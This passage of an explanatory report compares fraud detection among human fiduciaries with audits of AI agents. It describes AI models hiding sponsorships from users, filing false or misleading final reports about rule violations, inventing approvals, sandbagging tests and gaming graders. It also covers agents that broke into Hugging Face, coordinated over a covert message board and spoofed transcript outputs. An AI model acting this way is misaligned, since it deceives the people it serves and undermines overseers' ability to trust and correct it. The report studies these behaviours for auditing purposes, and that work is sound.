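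The 33% estimate also depends on the scrutiny of former Andersen clients having exposed all their fraud, which it surely didn't. If it exposed only 80%, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. Enron's collapse probably put other companies under more scrutiny too, which would also make normal detection look better than it is. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

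The estimate could also err the other way, because a nervous new auditor might demand corrections to aggressive accounts that another careful auditor would have accepted. Some of the "hidden" misconduct would then reflect a change in standards rather than something the old auditor missed. This is more of a worry for corrected accounts, which Dyck and colleagues don't count as fraud, than for cases that led to lawsuits. The figure for fraud that auditors exposed avoids some of this problem but rests on only 21 companies. The estimate has also changed since the 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which put the detected share at one quarter.

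If a third of workplace frauds came to light, and the shares in ACFE's survey were typical, tips would be the first to expose about 14 of every 100 frauds, internal audits five and external audits fewer than one. About 67 would stay hidden. The one-third figure comes from Dyck and colleagues' study of companies that misled their investors, and nobody knows whether it applies to employees. Kickbacks could easily be harder to find, since they can happen without any error in the accounts.

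In the Andersen study, new auditors with a strong motive to find trouble uncovered more of it at the same companies. Auditors in Gujarat likewise reported more pollution once the plants stopped paying them. Low detection rates in auditing can therefore be raised. But Andersen's clients had lost their auditor in a public scandal, and it would be hard to keep auditors as anxious every year as the ones who replaced Andersen.

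### Who exposes corporate fraud

In an earlier study, published in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who exposes fraud at large American companies. They found that it takes a wide range of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, as well as the auditors and the SEC, whose job is to look for it.

Dyck and colleagues retell a case from that study that helps explain why auditors can't uncover fraud alone. After a long investigation of the art trade, the US Department of Justice charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices. Shareholders then sued because Sotheby's hadn't disclosed that much of its revenue came from high prices it had arranged with its rival, Christie's. Sotheby's had broken no accounting rule, since its customers really had paid those prices, just as the purchasing agent's employer had paid Firm X £12,000 an order.

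Such cases are common. In 35% of the alleged securities frauds in the 2010 study, the company had failed to tell investors about some other violation of the law. An auditor could match every payment at Sotheby's to a sale without learning about the agreement with Christie's. Only someone who knew about the agreement or was investigating the whole industry could have found it.

The 2010 study also has a selection problem. It covers only companies with more than $750 million in assets and leaves out lawsuits that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Those rules remove frivolous claims but also real frauds that were small or hard to prove. Employees and journalists may play a different role in exposing theft from a family trust, which has no share price and probably no reporter following it.

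### Checking fiduciaries whom nobody suspects

Family trusts and similar arrangements often have few people who could report misconduct. A guardian who manages money for a confused elderly man may be the only person who sees the man's bank statements, and the man may not notice that anything is missing. Courts and governments therefore sometimes check fiduciaries without waiting for a complaint.

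New Jersey, for example, picks law firms at random and audits the accounts in which they hold clients' money. This avoids ACFE's main problem, because the auditors also examine honest lawyers. If they checked 500 lawyers and caught five stealing, about 1% of lawyers would be stealing in ways that such an audit can detect. The bank also keeps its own record of the account, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the lawyer's ledger. In Minnesota, court auditors examine accounts filed by conservators, who manage the finances of adults who can't do so themselves.

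The US Social Security Administration relies more heavily on self-reports. When someone can't manage their benefits, the agency pays a representative, and it asks many of these representatives to report each year how they spent the money. A representative who has kept $2,000 for himself can report it as spending on food and housing. Like the conflict-of-interest field in the purchasing agent's log, the form needs an outside check, such as a bank statement or a visit to the beneficiary.

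### Madoff's statements and the records nobody checked

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran one of the largest frauds in history for many years despite scrutiny from auditors, regulators and tipsters. He told clients that he was trading shares and options for them and sent them statements listing trades he had never made. He kept their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits, an arrangement known as a Ponzi scheme.

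Madoff's staff invented the trades afterwards from old market prices. A client who looked up a share in the newspaper would therefore have found that it had traded at about the price on the statement. This confirmed the price, but not whether anyone had bought the share, which was what the client needed to know.

An independent auditor should have been able to discover the fraud, but Madoff's auditor, David Friehling, ran a tiny suburban practice and had money invested with Madoff. Friehling later pleaded guilty to fraud charges and admitted that he hadn't audited the firm properly. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale gives an outside firm paid by the audited organisation 2 out of 3 for control. That score is far too generous for an auditor who had invested with his client.

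For its August 2009 report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the SEC Office of Inspector General looked for improper ties between Madoff's family and the SEC staff who had examined or investigated his firm. It found no evidence that any financial or other inappropriate connection had influenced their work. One SEC official had been in a relationship with Madoff's niece, but the inspector general did not find that this had affected the examinations.

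The SEC's examiners were independent, but they missed Madoff's fraud because they relied too much on what he gave them. American brokers hold most of their clients' shares through a central depository, the Depository Trust Company, which keeps its own record of each broker's holdings. Madoff claimed to be trading billions of dollars' worth of shares, and the depository's records would have shown that he held far less. SEC staff looked into his firm several times without checking his claims against those records.

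People had been warning the SEC about Madoff for years. In a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, the inspector general says the agency had "more than ample information in the form of detailed and substantive complaints". The best-known complaints came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's results. He worked out that the market didn't contain enough options for the strategy Madoff claimed to follow. He used public figures, so an examiner could have checked his finding without asking Madoff anything.

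Madoff's fraud came out in December 2008. During the financial crisis, clients asked for more money than he had. He told his sons the business was a lie, and they reported him to the authorities. An investigator filling in ACFE's survey could reasonably call this a confession or a tip, but neither answer would record that outsiders had given the SEC good reason to check his trades years earlier.

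## Experiments on AI models: self-reports and outside audits

Surveys of human fraud miss cases that nobody detected. Researchers can avoid this problem with AI models by planting the misconduct themselves. They can give a model a secret instruction in half of its runs, ask it afterwards whether it had one, and count the right and wrong answers. They can also repeat the same task hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a trustee.

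The misconduct in these tests is artificial, though. A model that follows a researcher's secret instruction may be easier to question than one that learned to misbehave in training, and none of the models profits financially from its misconduct.

### Flights with a sponsor

In the software version of the Firm X case, the money goes to the operator and the AI agent only has an instruction to prefer Firm X. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in a similar position. Each model acted as an assistant on a flight-booking site that earns a commission from a few airlines. The system prompt encouraged, but didn't order, the model to prioritise those airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

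Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. (The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.)

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models told users that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 failed to do so 89% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time, even though it favoured the sponsor less than most models did. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent which usually resists a conflict of interest will also disclose it.

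Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. They ran each test 100 times on each model. In one test, the user asked for a recommendation. In another, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative.

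| | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up a sponsored alternative to the user's choice | 42% | 45% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when bringing one up | 72% | 69% |

The averages hide large differences. Phi-4-mini recommended the sponsored flight in 17% of trials and Qwen3.5-9B in 81%.

Maier and colleagues then varied the site's commission and the user's wealth in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight. But the model recommended that flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000.

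GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured a sponsor paying 1% about as often as one paying 20%. An auditor of human buyers would sensibly start with the suppliers that could pay the most, because larger kickbacks tempt people more, but that approach would not have worked on this model. The model is old, and nobody has shown that current ones behave the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume that small payments are harmless.

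Users could easily protect themselves in these tests by asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With that request, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time, down from 47%, and the two OpenAI models never did. The table may not have been the main reason, since telling the assistant to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule was enough to cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%. By contrast, the operator's most effective fix, a system prompt that told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

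The company that buys from Firm X could likewise ask its purchasing software for a table of every supplier's price. This would help if the software had received a rival's £10,000 quote, but if the operator had removed the rivals from the software's data, the table would list only Firm X.

A comparison also doesn't help someone who shouldn't buy the product at all. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. A program counted the promotions by searching for the lenders' names and similar phrases, so it would also have counted a reply that warned against a lender by name. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%.

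These results show what models do when an operator's prompt includes a sponsor, but they don't measure how often operators write such prompts. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, the big platforms' documentation mostly describes labelled adverts that are separate from the assistant's answer. In ChatGPT, for instance, they may appear below the response for some users. But that documentation is also a self-report, and a user who sees a labelled advert below an answer can't tell whether the system prompt also mentions a sponsor.

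### Sponsors that appear in the reasoning but not in the reply

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the user often doesn't see it. Maier and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each reply concealed the sponsorship, and at first they mistakenly let the judge read the reasoning too. It found concealment only 3% of the time, because the models had copied the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt into their reasoning and the judge counted this as disclosure. When the judge saw only what the user would see, it found concealment roughly 70% of the time, as reported in the table.

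This mistake allowed a useful comparison because the same runs generated both records. The user's copy of the conversation often didn't mention the sponsor, while the operator's transcript did. An auditor with the transcripts could have found many conflicts of interest that the users couldn't.

However, the sponsorship appeared in the reasoning only because the system prompt contained it. In the shopping test in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the platform steers the sale through its questions, and the part of the system that makes the recommendation receives no information about sponsorship. Its reasoning can therefore be complete and honest without mentioning a sponsor. An auditor would have to examine how the platform chose the questions.

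A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites work by Miles Turpin and others, who trained models to mention the cues in a prompt and found that this could also lead them to mention in their reasoning when they were exploiting a flaw in the scoring used to train them. What a model writes in its reasoning therefore depends partly on its training, and a transcript that doesn't mention a sponsor is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

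The disclosure rates also depend on the judge. Maier and colleagues had three AI models judge the same 1,000 replies from the test in which the user had already chosen an airline. GPT-4o found concealed sponsorship in 33% of them and GPT-4o mini in 34%, but gpt-oss-120b found it in only 5%. These percentages are of all 1,000 replies, including those that didn't bring up a sponsor. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a reply had brought up a sponsored flight. Whether a reply "clearly" discloses something is partly a matter of opinion, so an auditor who reports a disclosure rate should also publish the criteria for a clear disclosure and have people check a sample.

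A test can avoid much of this disagreement by using facts that don't need interpreting. In an example from *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asks an AI agent to move everything rated below 4.2 from an online shopping cart to a wish list. One item is a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. If the agent reports that it has finished but the umbrella is still in the cart, the report is false. An evaluator can establish this from the rating and the cart without deciding what counts as clear.

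### Asking a model what it usually does

Instead of examining transcripts, a company could ask its purchasing software whether it would hide a conflict of interest. The answer would probably be reassuring but not very informative.

*AgentHabit* (2026) compares what 14 models report about their habits with records of their work on everyday tasks. Each model answered multiple-choice questions ten times and was told to describe its typical rather than ideal behaviour. In 96.4% of the answers about correcting mistakes, the model chose the option saying that it explicitly admits them, but the task records contained explicit admissions only 22.9% of the time. Not all the self-reports were favourable, as the models often reported that they kept to constraints inconsistently.

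In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers reflect any knowledge specific to the model giving them. They measured how models behaved in nine tests, on behaviours such as lying under pressure and misusing a tool, and asked each model to predict its own results. The models' predictions were no more accurate than their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The only reliable effect of asking in the first person was to make harmful behaviour sound rarer.

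The company would get a more accurate answer by asking how AI agents in general treat sponsors. Training a model on the record of its own behaviour taught it to make some narrow predictions, but also changed that behaviour, which made the record out of date.

These studies are about general habits. A question about something the model has just done should be easier to answer accurately, because the instructions and actions may still be in its context, the text it can draw on. But the model can still answer falsely. Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying that it had taken a harmful action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, when researchers asked follow-up questions.

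### Training a model to admit a secret objective

Li and colleagues tried to make such denials rarer. They trained a model on a very simple kind of confession and then tested whether it would confess to something more serious.

The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it gives a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, which contain nothing about secret objectives.

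The researchers then gave the model four long tasks in which it had to pursue a secret objective alongside the user's request. One closely resembles the Firm X case. The user asked for help with a conference, including flights for every visitor, and the system prompt contained an instruction to book only with American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In the other tasks, the model had to share the user's location with an outsider, get the user's email address, or send the user a suspicious link. The model was also instructed to keep the objective confidential. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times with the secret objective and 20 times without it, and questioned the model after each run.

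Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. The trained version nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the innocent runs. Li and colleagues summarise the result as an F1 score, which combines the detection rate $d$ with the share $q$ of confessions that were true:

$$F_1=\frac{2dq}{d+q}.$$

Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0, and the trained version averaged 0.98. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent runs and so few false confessions, 0.98 implies a detection rate of about 96%.

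If a method this good worked on the group of 1,000 purchasing agents, 20 of whom take kickbacks, it would flag about 19 of the guilty and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten of the innocent. About two-thirds of those it flagged would be guilty, compared with one in four for the software that looked for repeated orders.

Identifying the secret objective was harder. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and counted a detail as found if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interviews. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while ordinary GPT-4.1 revealed none.

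### When the confessions fail

The interviews worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and then moved to open ones, because the model tended to build on its first honest answer. Removing the multiple-choice question and asking "What is your secret objective?" more openly led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had done harm also worked less well than questions about secret objectives. Booking an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful, so a "no" to the harm question might be sincere.

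The researchers also gave the model a cover story, an innocent-sounding second objective to mention if anyone became suspicious. The trained model revealed as much as before on three of the four tasks but less on the fourth.

The results also depended on how the model was trained. When Li and colleagues wrote false answers for the model and trained it only to admit that they were false, not to produce them, it stopped revealing any details of its secret objectives. The confessions had to match what the model apparently believed. In a variation with very hard questions, which the model consistently got wrong, training it to call the correct answer true removed most of the benefit, while training it to call its own mistaken answer true restored much of it. A developer who trains a model on accurate confessions that contradict its beliefs might therefore get a less honest model.

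The trained model completed its secret objectives and evaded an AI monitor about as often as it had before training. It also confessed to receiving the instruction whether or not it had carried it out, so the company would learn from its confession that the software had been told to prefer Firm X, but not how many orders this had affected.

The trained model may also have confessed more because it had become worse at obeying system prompts, since the system prompt told it to keep the secret. In a separate test, it followed conflicting system instructions 61% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause.

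The secret objective was written in the system prompt, so an auditor who could read the prompt wouldn't have needed a confession. The method would be most useful when the auditor can't see the prompt, or when the objective came from training and isn't written down anywhere. Li and colleagues didn't test objectives that came from training, and they warn that a model may pursue one without being able to describe it.

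### How much access an outside auditor needs

Some researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives. Li and colleagues credit the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others, with introducing the alignment audit. This is an investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved is secretly pursuing something else. Marks and others used a flawed reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, to produce a model with a hidden objective. They then judged auditing techniques by how much each helped expose it. This is similar to secretly arranging conflicts of interest in 20 of 100 purchases and giving the files to the company's auditors.

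One technique that recovered some hints in that exercise is to write the start of the model's answer for it. Li and colleagues tested this technique on Claude Sonnet 4 with the same four tasks, and their results show how much an auditor's findings can depend on her access.

Without confession training, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details of its secret objective when the auditor asked ordinary questions. It revealed up to 71% when the auditor could insert a fake earlier reply in which the model admitted to a secret objective. When the auditor could write the opening words of the model's next answer, such as "My secret objective is", it revealed all the details on every task.

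The cover story worked much better against this method than against the trained GPT-4.1. When Claude Sonnet 4 had an innocent objective to offer, it mentioned that objective in at least 97% of the interviews, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. The method forces the model to answer, but the model could answer with the cover story. The auditor would then have two confessions and could not tell from the interview which was true.

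An outside auditor may not be able to use either method. When Li and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic let customers write the start of an answer but not retrain the model, and OpenAI allowed the reverse. An auditor working for Firm X's customer could probably only chat with the model, unless the operator or the model's vendor agreed to give more access.

Li and colleagues also gave the confession training to a separate copy of GPT-4.1. The ordinary version did the work, and the trained copy then answered questions about the transcript as if it had done the work itself. The copy detected secret objectives almost as well as before, but it revealed fewer of the details and the cover story fooled it more easily. With this arrangement, an operator could keep using the ordinary version for work and use the more honest copy only for audits.

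The same experiment included an AI monitor that read the transcripts and rated how suspicious each one looked. It detected almost nothing, while the trained model's confessions detected almost everything. Li and colleagues chose tasks on which the monitor was likely to fail, to see whether confessions would help there, so the result doesn't show that self-reports are better than outside monitoring.

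### Final reports after an agent has broken a rule

A fairer comparison would use an outside record that doesn't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Unfinished-Bench*, which gave 12 open models office work in seven invented organisations. Every task had a goal that the agent couldn't fully meet without breaking a rule. In one, the agent was asked to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. Nobody was available to sign or give permission, so the agent could comply only by stopping and reporting that the work was unfinished.

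A separate server kept the organisation's data and a log of everything the agent did with its work tools. A program used both to decide whether the agent had broken the rule. The agent's own account of its work did not affect the result.

Lee and colleagues ran each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent was told to keep going until the work was done and got an automatic reminder whenever it stopped early. These are the average violation rates.

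| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the cases where an agent under pressure broke a rule stated in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. A company that doesn't want its purchasing software to deal with a relative's firm should therefore probably put that rule in the software's instructions rather than leave it in the procurement manual.

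The researchers then looked at what the agents' final reports said about 178 of these violations.

| Final report | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation without justifying it | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

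A manager who relied on the agents to report their own violations would have learned of 67 of the 178, or 38%. One who also knew the rules and read carefully could have recognised the 49 violations that the reports described without identifying as violations, bringing the total to 65%. For example, the agent with the research grant eventually paid it through a procedure meant only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. Its report said that it had used this method "as per the documentation".

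The models that broke the rules more often reported a smaller share of their violations. The six models with high violation rates disclosed 24 of their 119 violations in the sample (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%).

Some agents put false information in the organisation's own records. One was handling a regulatory filing that still needed the finance director's signature. It added a note that he had approved the filing by email, submitted it, and reported the approval as a fact. Another published a status update that went to 6,412 email subscribers, then reported that the update was still a draft. An auditor could disprove the second agent's report using the server's log, but would have to know that the email didn't exist to disprove the first agent's.

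The agents' written reasoning revealed more than their reports. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the transcripts of 98 violations of rules that were in a document. In 87 of them, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead.

The 38% disclosure rate applies only to this sample, which is limited to violations that happened under pressure and didn't happen when the same model did the same task without it. The rate also depends on Claude Sonnet 5.5's classification of the reports. The study doesn't cover any proprietary models, and it can't provide a detection rate for the tool logs because the researchers used those logs to define what counted as a violation. The agents were trying too hard to finish the job and had no hidden interest to protect. An agent with a sponsor might report its conduct better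 or worse.

### What a transcript shows that a score doesn't

Companies often choose AI agents by their scores on standard tests, which usually record only whether the agent finished each task correctly. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators also need to read the transcripts. Their examples include agents that looked up the answers online, altered the program that graded them, or charged customers more than double the correct amount. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because a good score would bring a penalty.

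Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on an airline customer-service test with 50 tasks. In each task, a simulated customer asks for something, such as a refund, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy. They used results from 13 models and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts.

Reading the transcripts showed that half the tasks were faulty. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers removed these 25 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

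Some of this increase was inevitable because the researchers began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing those raises the average whatever the reason for the failures. The two averages imply that agents passed only 1.6% of the faulty tasks, since $2\times 20.8-40.0=1.6$. The transcripts are still good evidence that the tests were at fault, and another group independently found many of the same errors. But the higher score doesn't prove that the agents would have passed repaired versions of the tasks.

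The other result is more relevant to loyalty. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

A transcript can also make a model look worse than it is. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues mention, o3 considered underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its score would be the same as if it had never considered underperforming. Knowing about such thoughts is useful, but software that flagged every one as misconduct would produce false alarms.

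Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis has some of the problems it is meant to solve. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, the pressure to finish more than doubled the size of a typical transcript. People therefore use AI judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's labels with human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the judge's instructions. For rare and serious misconduct, they would worry more about missed cases than about false alarms, since a person can check the few transcripts that the judge flags.

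The judge also needs to see all of the agent's instructions. To a judge who hasn't seen the system prompt, ten orders from Firm X could look like a reasonable preference for a reliable supplier. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs along with test scores. Where privacy or trade secrets are a concern, they propose removing sensitive details and giving access only to independent evaluators.

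### When the audited model can answer back

The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment on whether having to listen to the party it is auditing makes an AI auditor more lenient. One AI model, the actor, had to justify a decision about purchasing, granting someone access to a system, or approving an AI model for release, and another AI model audited the decision. In each of the 150 cases, the actor had some evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy the policy.

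The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the actor could then respond before the auditor gave its final verdict. A separate scorer checked whether the response contained any new evidence.

The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the actor couldn't respond. When the actor could respond, the auditor changed its verdict from suspicious to compliant in 12% of cases without receiving new evidence. In a typical failure, the auditor noticed that an AI model had done well overall but badly for some small-business customers. The actor conceded the point but suggested approving the model with a caveat and retesting it later, and the auditor agreed.

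The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. If the auditor's true error rate were 12% in both situations, it would still get 25 out of 25 right about 4% of the time. The post also doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to the ones a company would use.

Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation as evidence reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining errors all involved approving AI models for release. Most occurred when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning, which let it tailor its reply to the specific point that was still unresolved.

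Unlike the old auditors in Gujarat, this AI auditor had no financial tie to the party it audited, but hearing the actor's side apparently made it more lenient. Hiring an outside firm to run the auditor wouldn't remove that influence. Using a model from a different family might reduce the errors the auditor shares with the actor, but that model could be just as easy to persuade.

The post suggests a stricter procedure. If the auditor says something is unproven, it shouldn't later approve the decision unless it receives evidence on that point, or withdraws the objection and explains why. In the Firm X case, an auditor might object that the file contains no rival quotes. The purchasing agent could reply that the parts are specialised and that Firm X has always delivered on time. Under the stricter rule, the objection would stand until she produced a quote or the auditor withdrew it and explained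 why no quote was necessary.

The author worries that this would be too rigid, because a good explanation can legitimately change an auditor's mind even if it contains no new facts. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because every case lacked sufficient evidence. An auditor that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. To find the right balance, someone would have to repeat the test with a mix of justified and unjustified decisions and count how many honest actors the stricter auditor rejected.

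## Incidents with AI agents, and the logs and audits that laws require

In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the companies had to find the misconduct in their own records. Unlike researchers who plant misconduct in a model, they did not know in advance where to look.

The agents in these incidents acted without authorisation, but the published accounts don't describe any attempt to profit. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, whereas a secret commission may leave none in any record the principal can see. The incidents are therefore evidence of how long companies take to notice what is already in their logs and of whether agents falsify those logs, but they aren't direct evidence of whether a log can reveal a hidden interest.

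### The breach at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure hacking ability, and OpenAI had intended them to work without internet access.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses an AI model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security records, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

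The log recorded what the intruder did, but Hugging Face still didn't know which AI model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work but hadn't connected them with a break-in at another company.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and tightened some controls, but restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response hadn't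 grasped the significance of the message board.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

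OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, and 23 days from the June alert, to work out what its agents had done. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view, to which OpenAI later added the attacker's identity. Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name, but comparing the two companies' records settled the question within a day.

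More logging would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI's staff had records and alerts for weeks before the break-in. They twice correctly traced the activity to agents, but then treated it as a problem they could contain. A company whose software flagged ten orders in a row from Firm X could make the same mistake if the person who received the alert had no reason to think it was serious.

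### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

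Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to complete and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The investigators also found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". All the false entries they found were small tests like this one. The agents aimed to convince the scoring program that they had solved their exercises in the approved way. The agents expected the program to read their transcripts, but OpenAI had never set up that check. METR found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

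Someone who expects an auditor to look for three quotes may likewise forge them. The prospect of an audit makes misconduct less attractive in the economic models, but it gave these agents a reason to work on faking the evidence.

The false entries are a serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale assumes that an agent can't rewrite its operator's machine log, but some of OpenAI's agents could falsify output before the system recorded it, so a tamper-evident log would not have exposed this.

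But the agents made little effort to falsify their written reasoning, and many discussed the false entries openly there. The entries would have been harder to detect for an auditor who saw only the recorded actions. OpenAI plans to monitor agents' reasoning more closely, although later training could lead agents to disclose less in it.

METR also tested whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board, which recorded many of the same events. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the dataset contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

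Auditors look for unrecorded debts in much the same way. However, the agents had also written the messages on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR found no case in which an agent had successfully edited or deleted a message, but couldn't rule it out.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI largely decided what the investigators could examine. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and its agreement with METR excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR couldn't run the unreleased model behind roughly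 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Because of these limits, the account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. An investigator with a broader mandate might still have found warnings that OpenAI left out, or learned why the staff on call let the June run continue.

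The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack, to analyse them. OpenAI had to switch off some safeguards because they blocked this work, much as other companies' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's. The model made mistakes. For example, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

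Ghanem and Al-Bander would give this investigation a low grade for shared technology. They would also give it only a 1 for evidence if OpenAI could have rewritten the records it supplied. METR did better on financial independence because it took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR depends on AI companies' willingness to let it investigate. It acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its incentive is similar to that of auditors under Gujarat's old system, whose clients paid them, though the pressure is milder.

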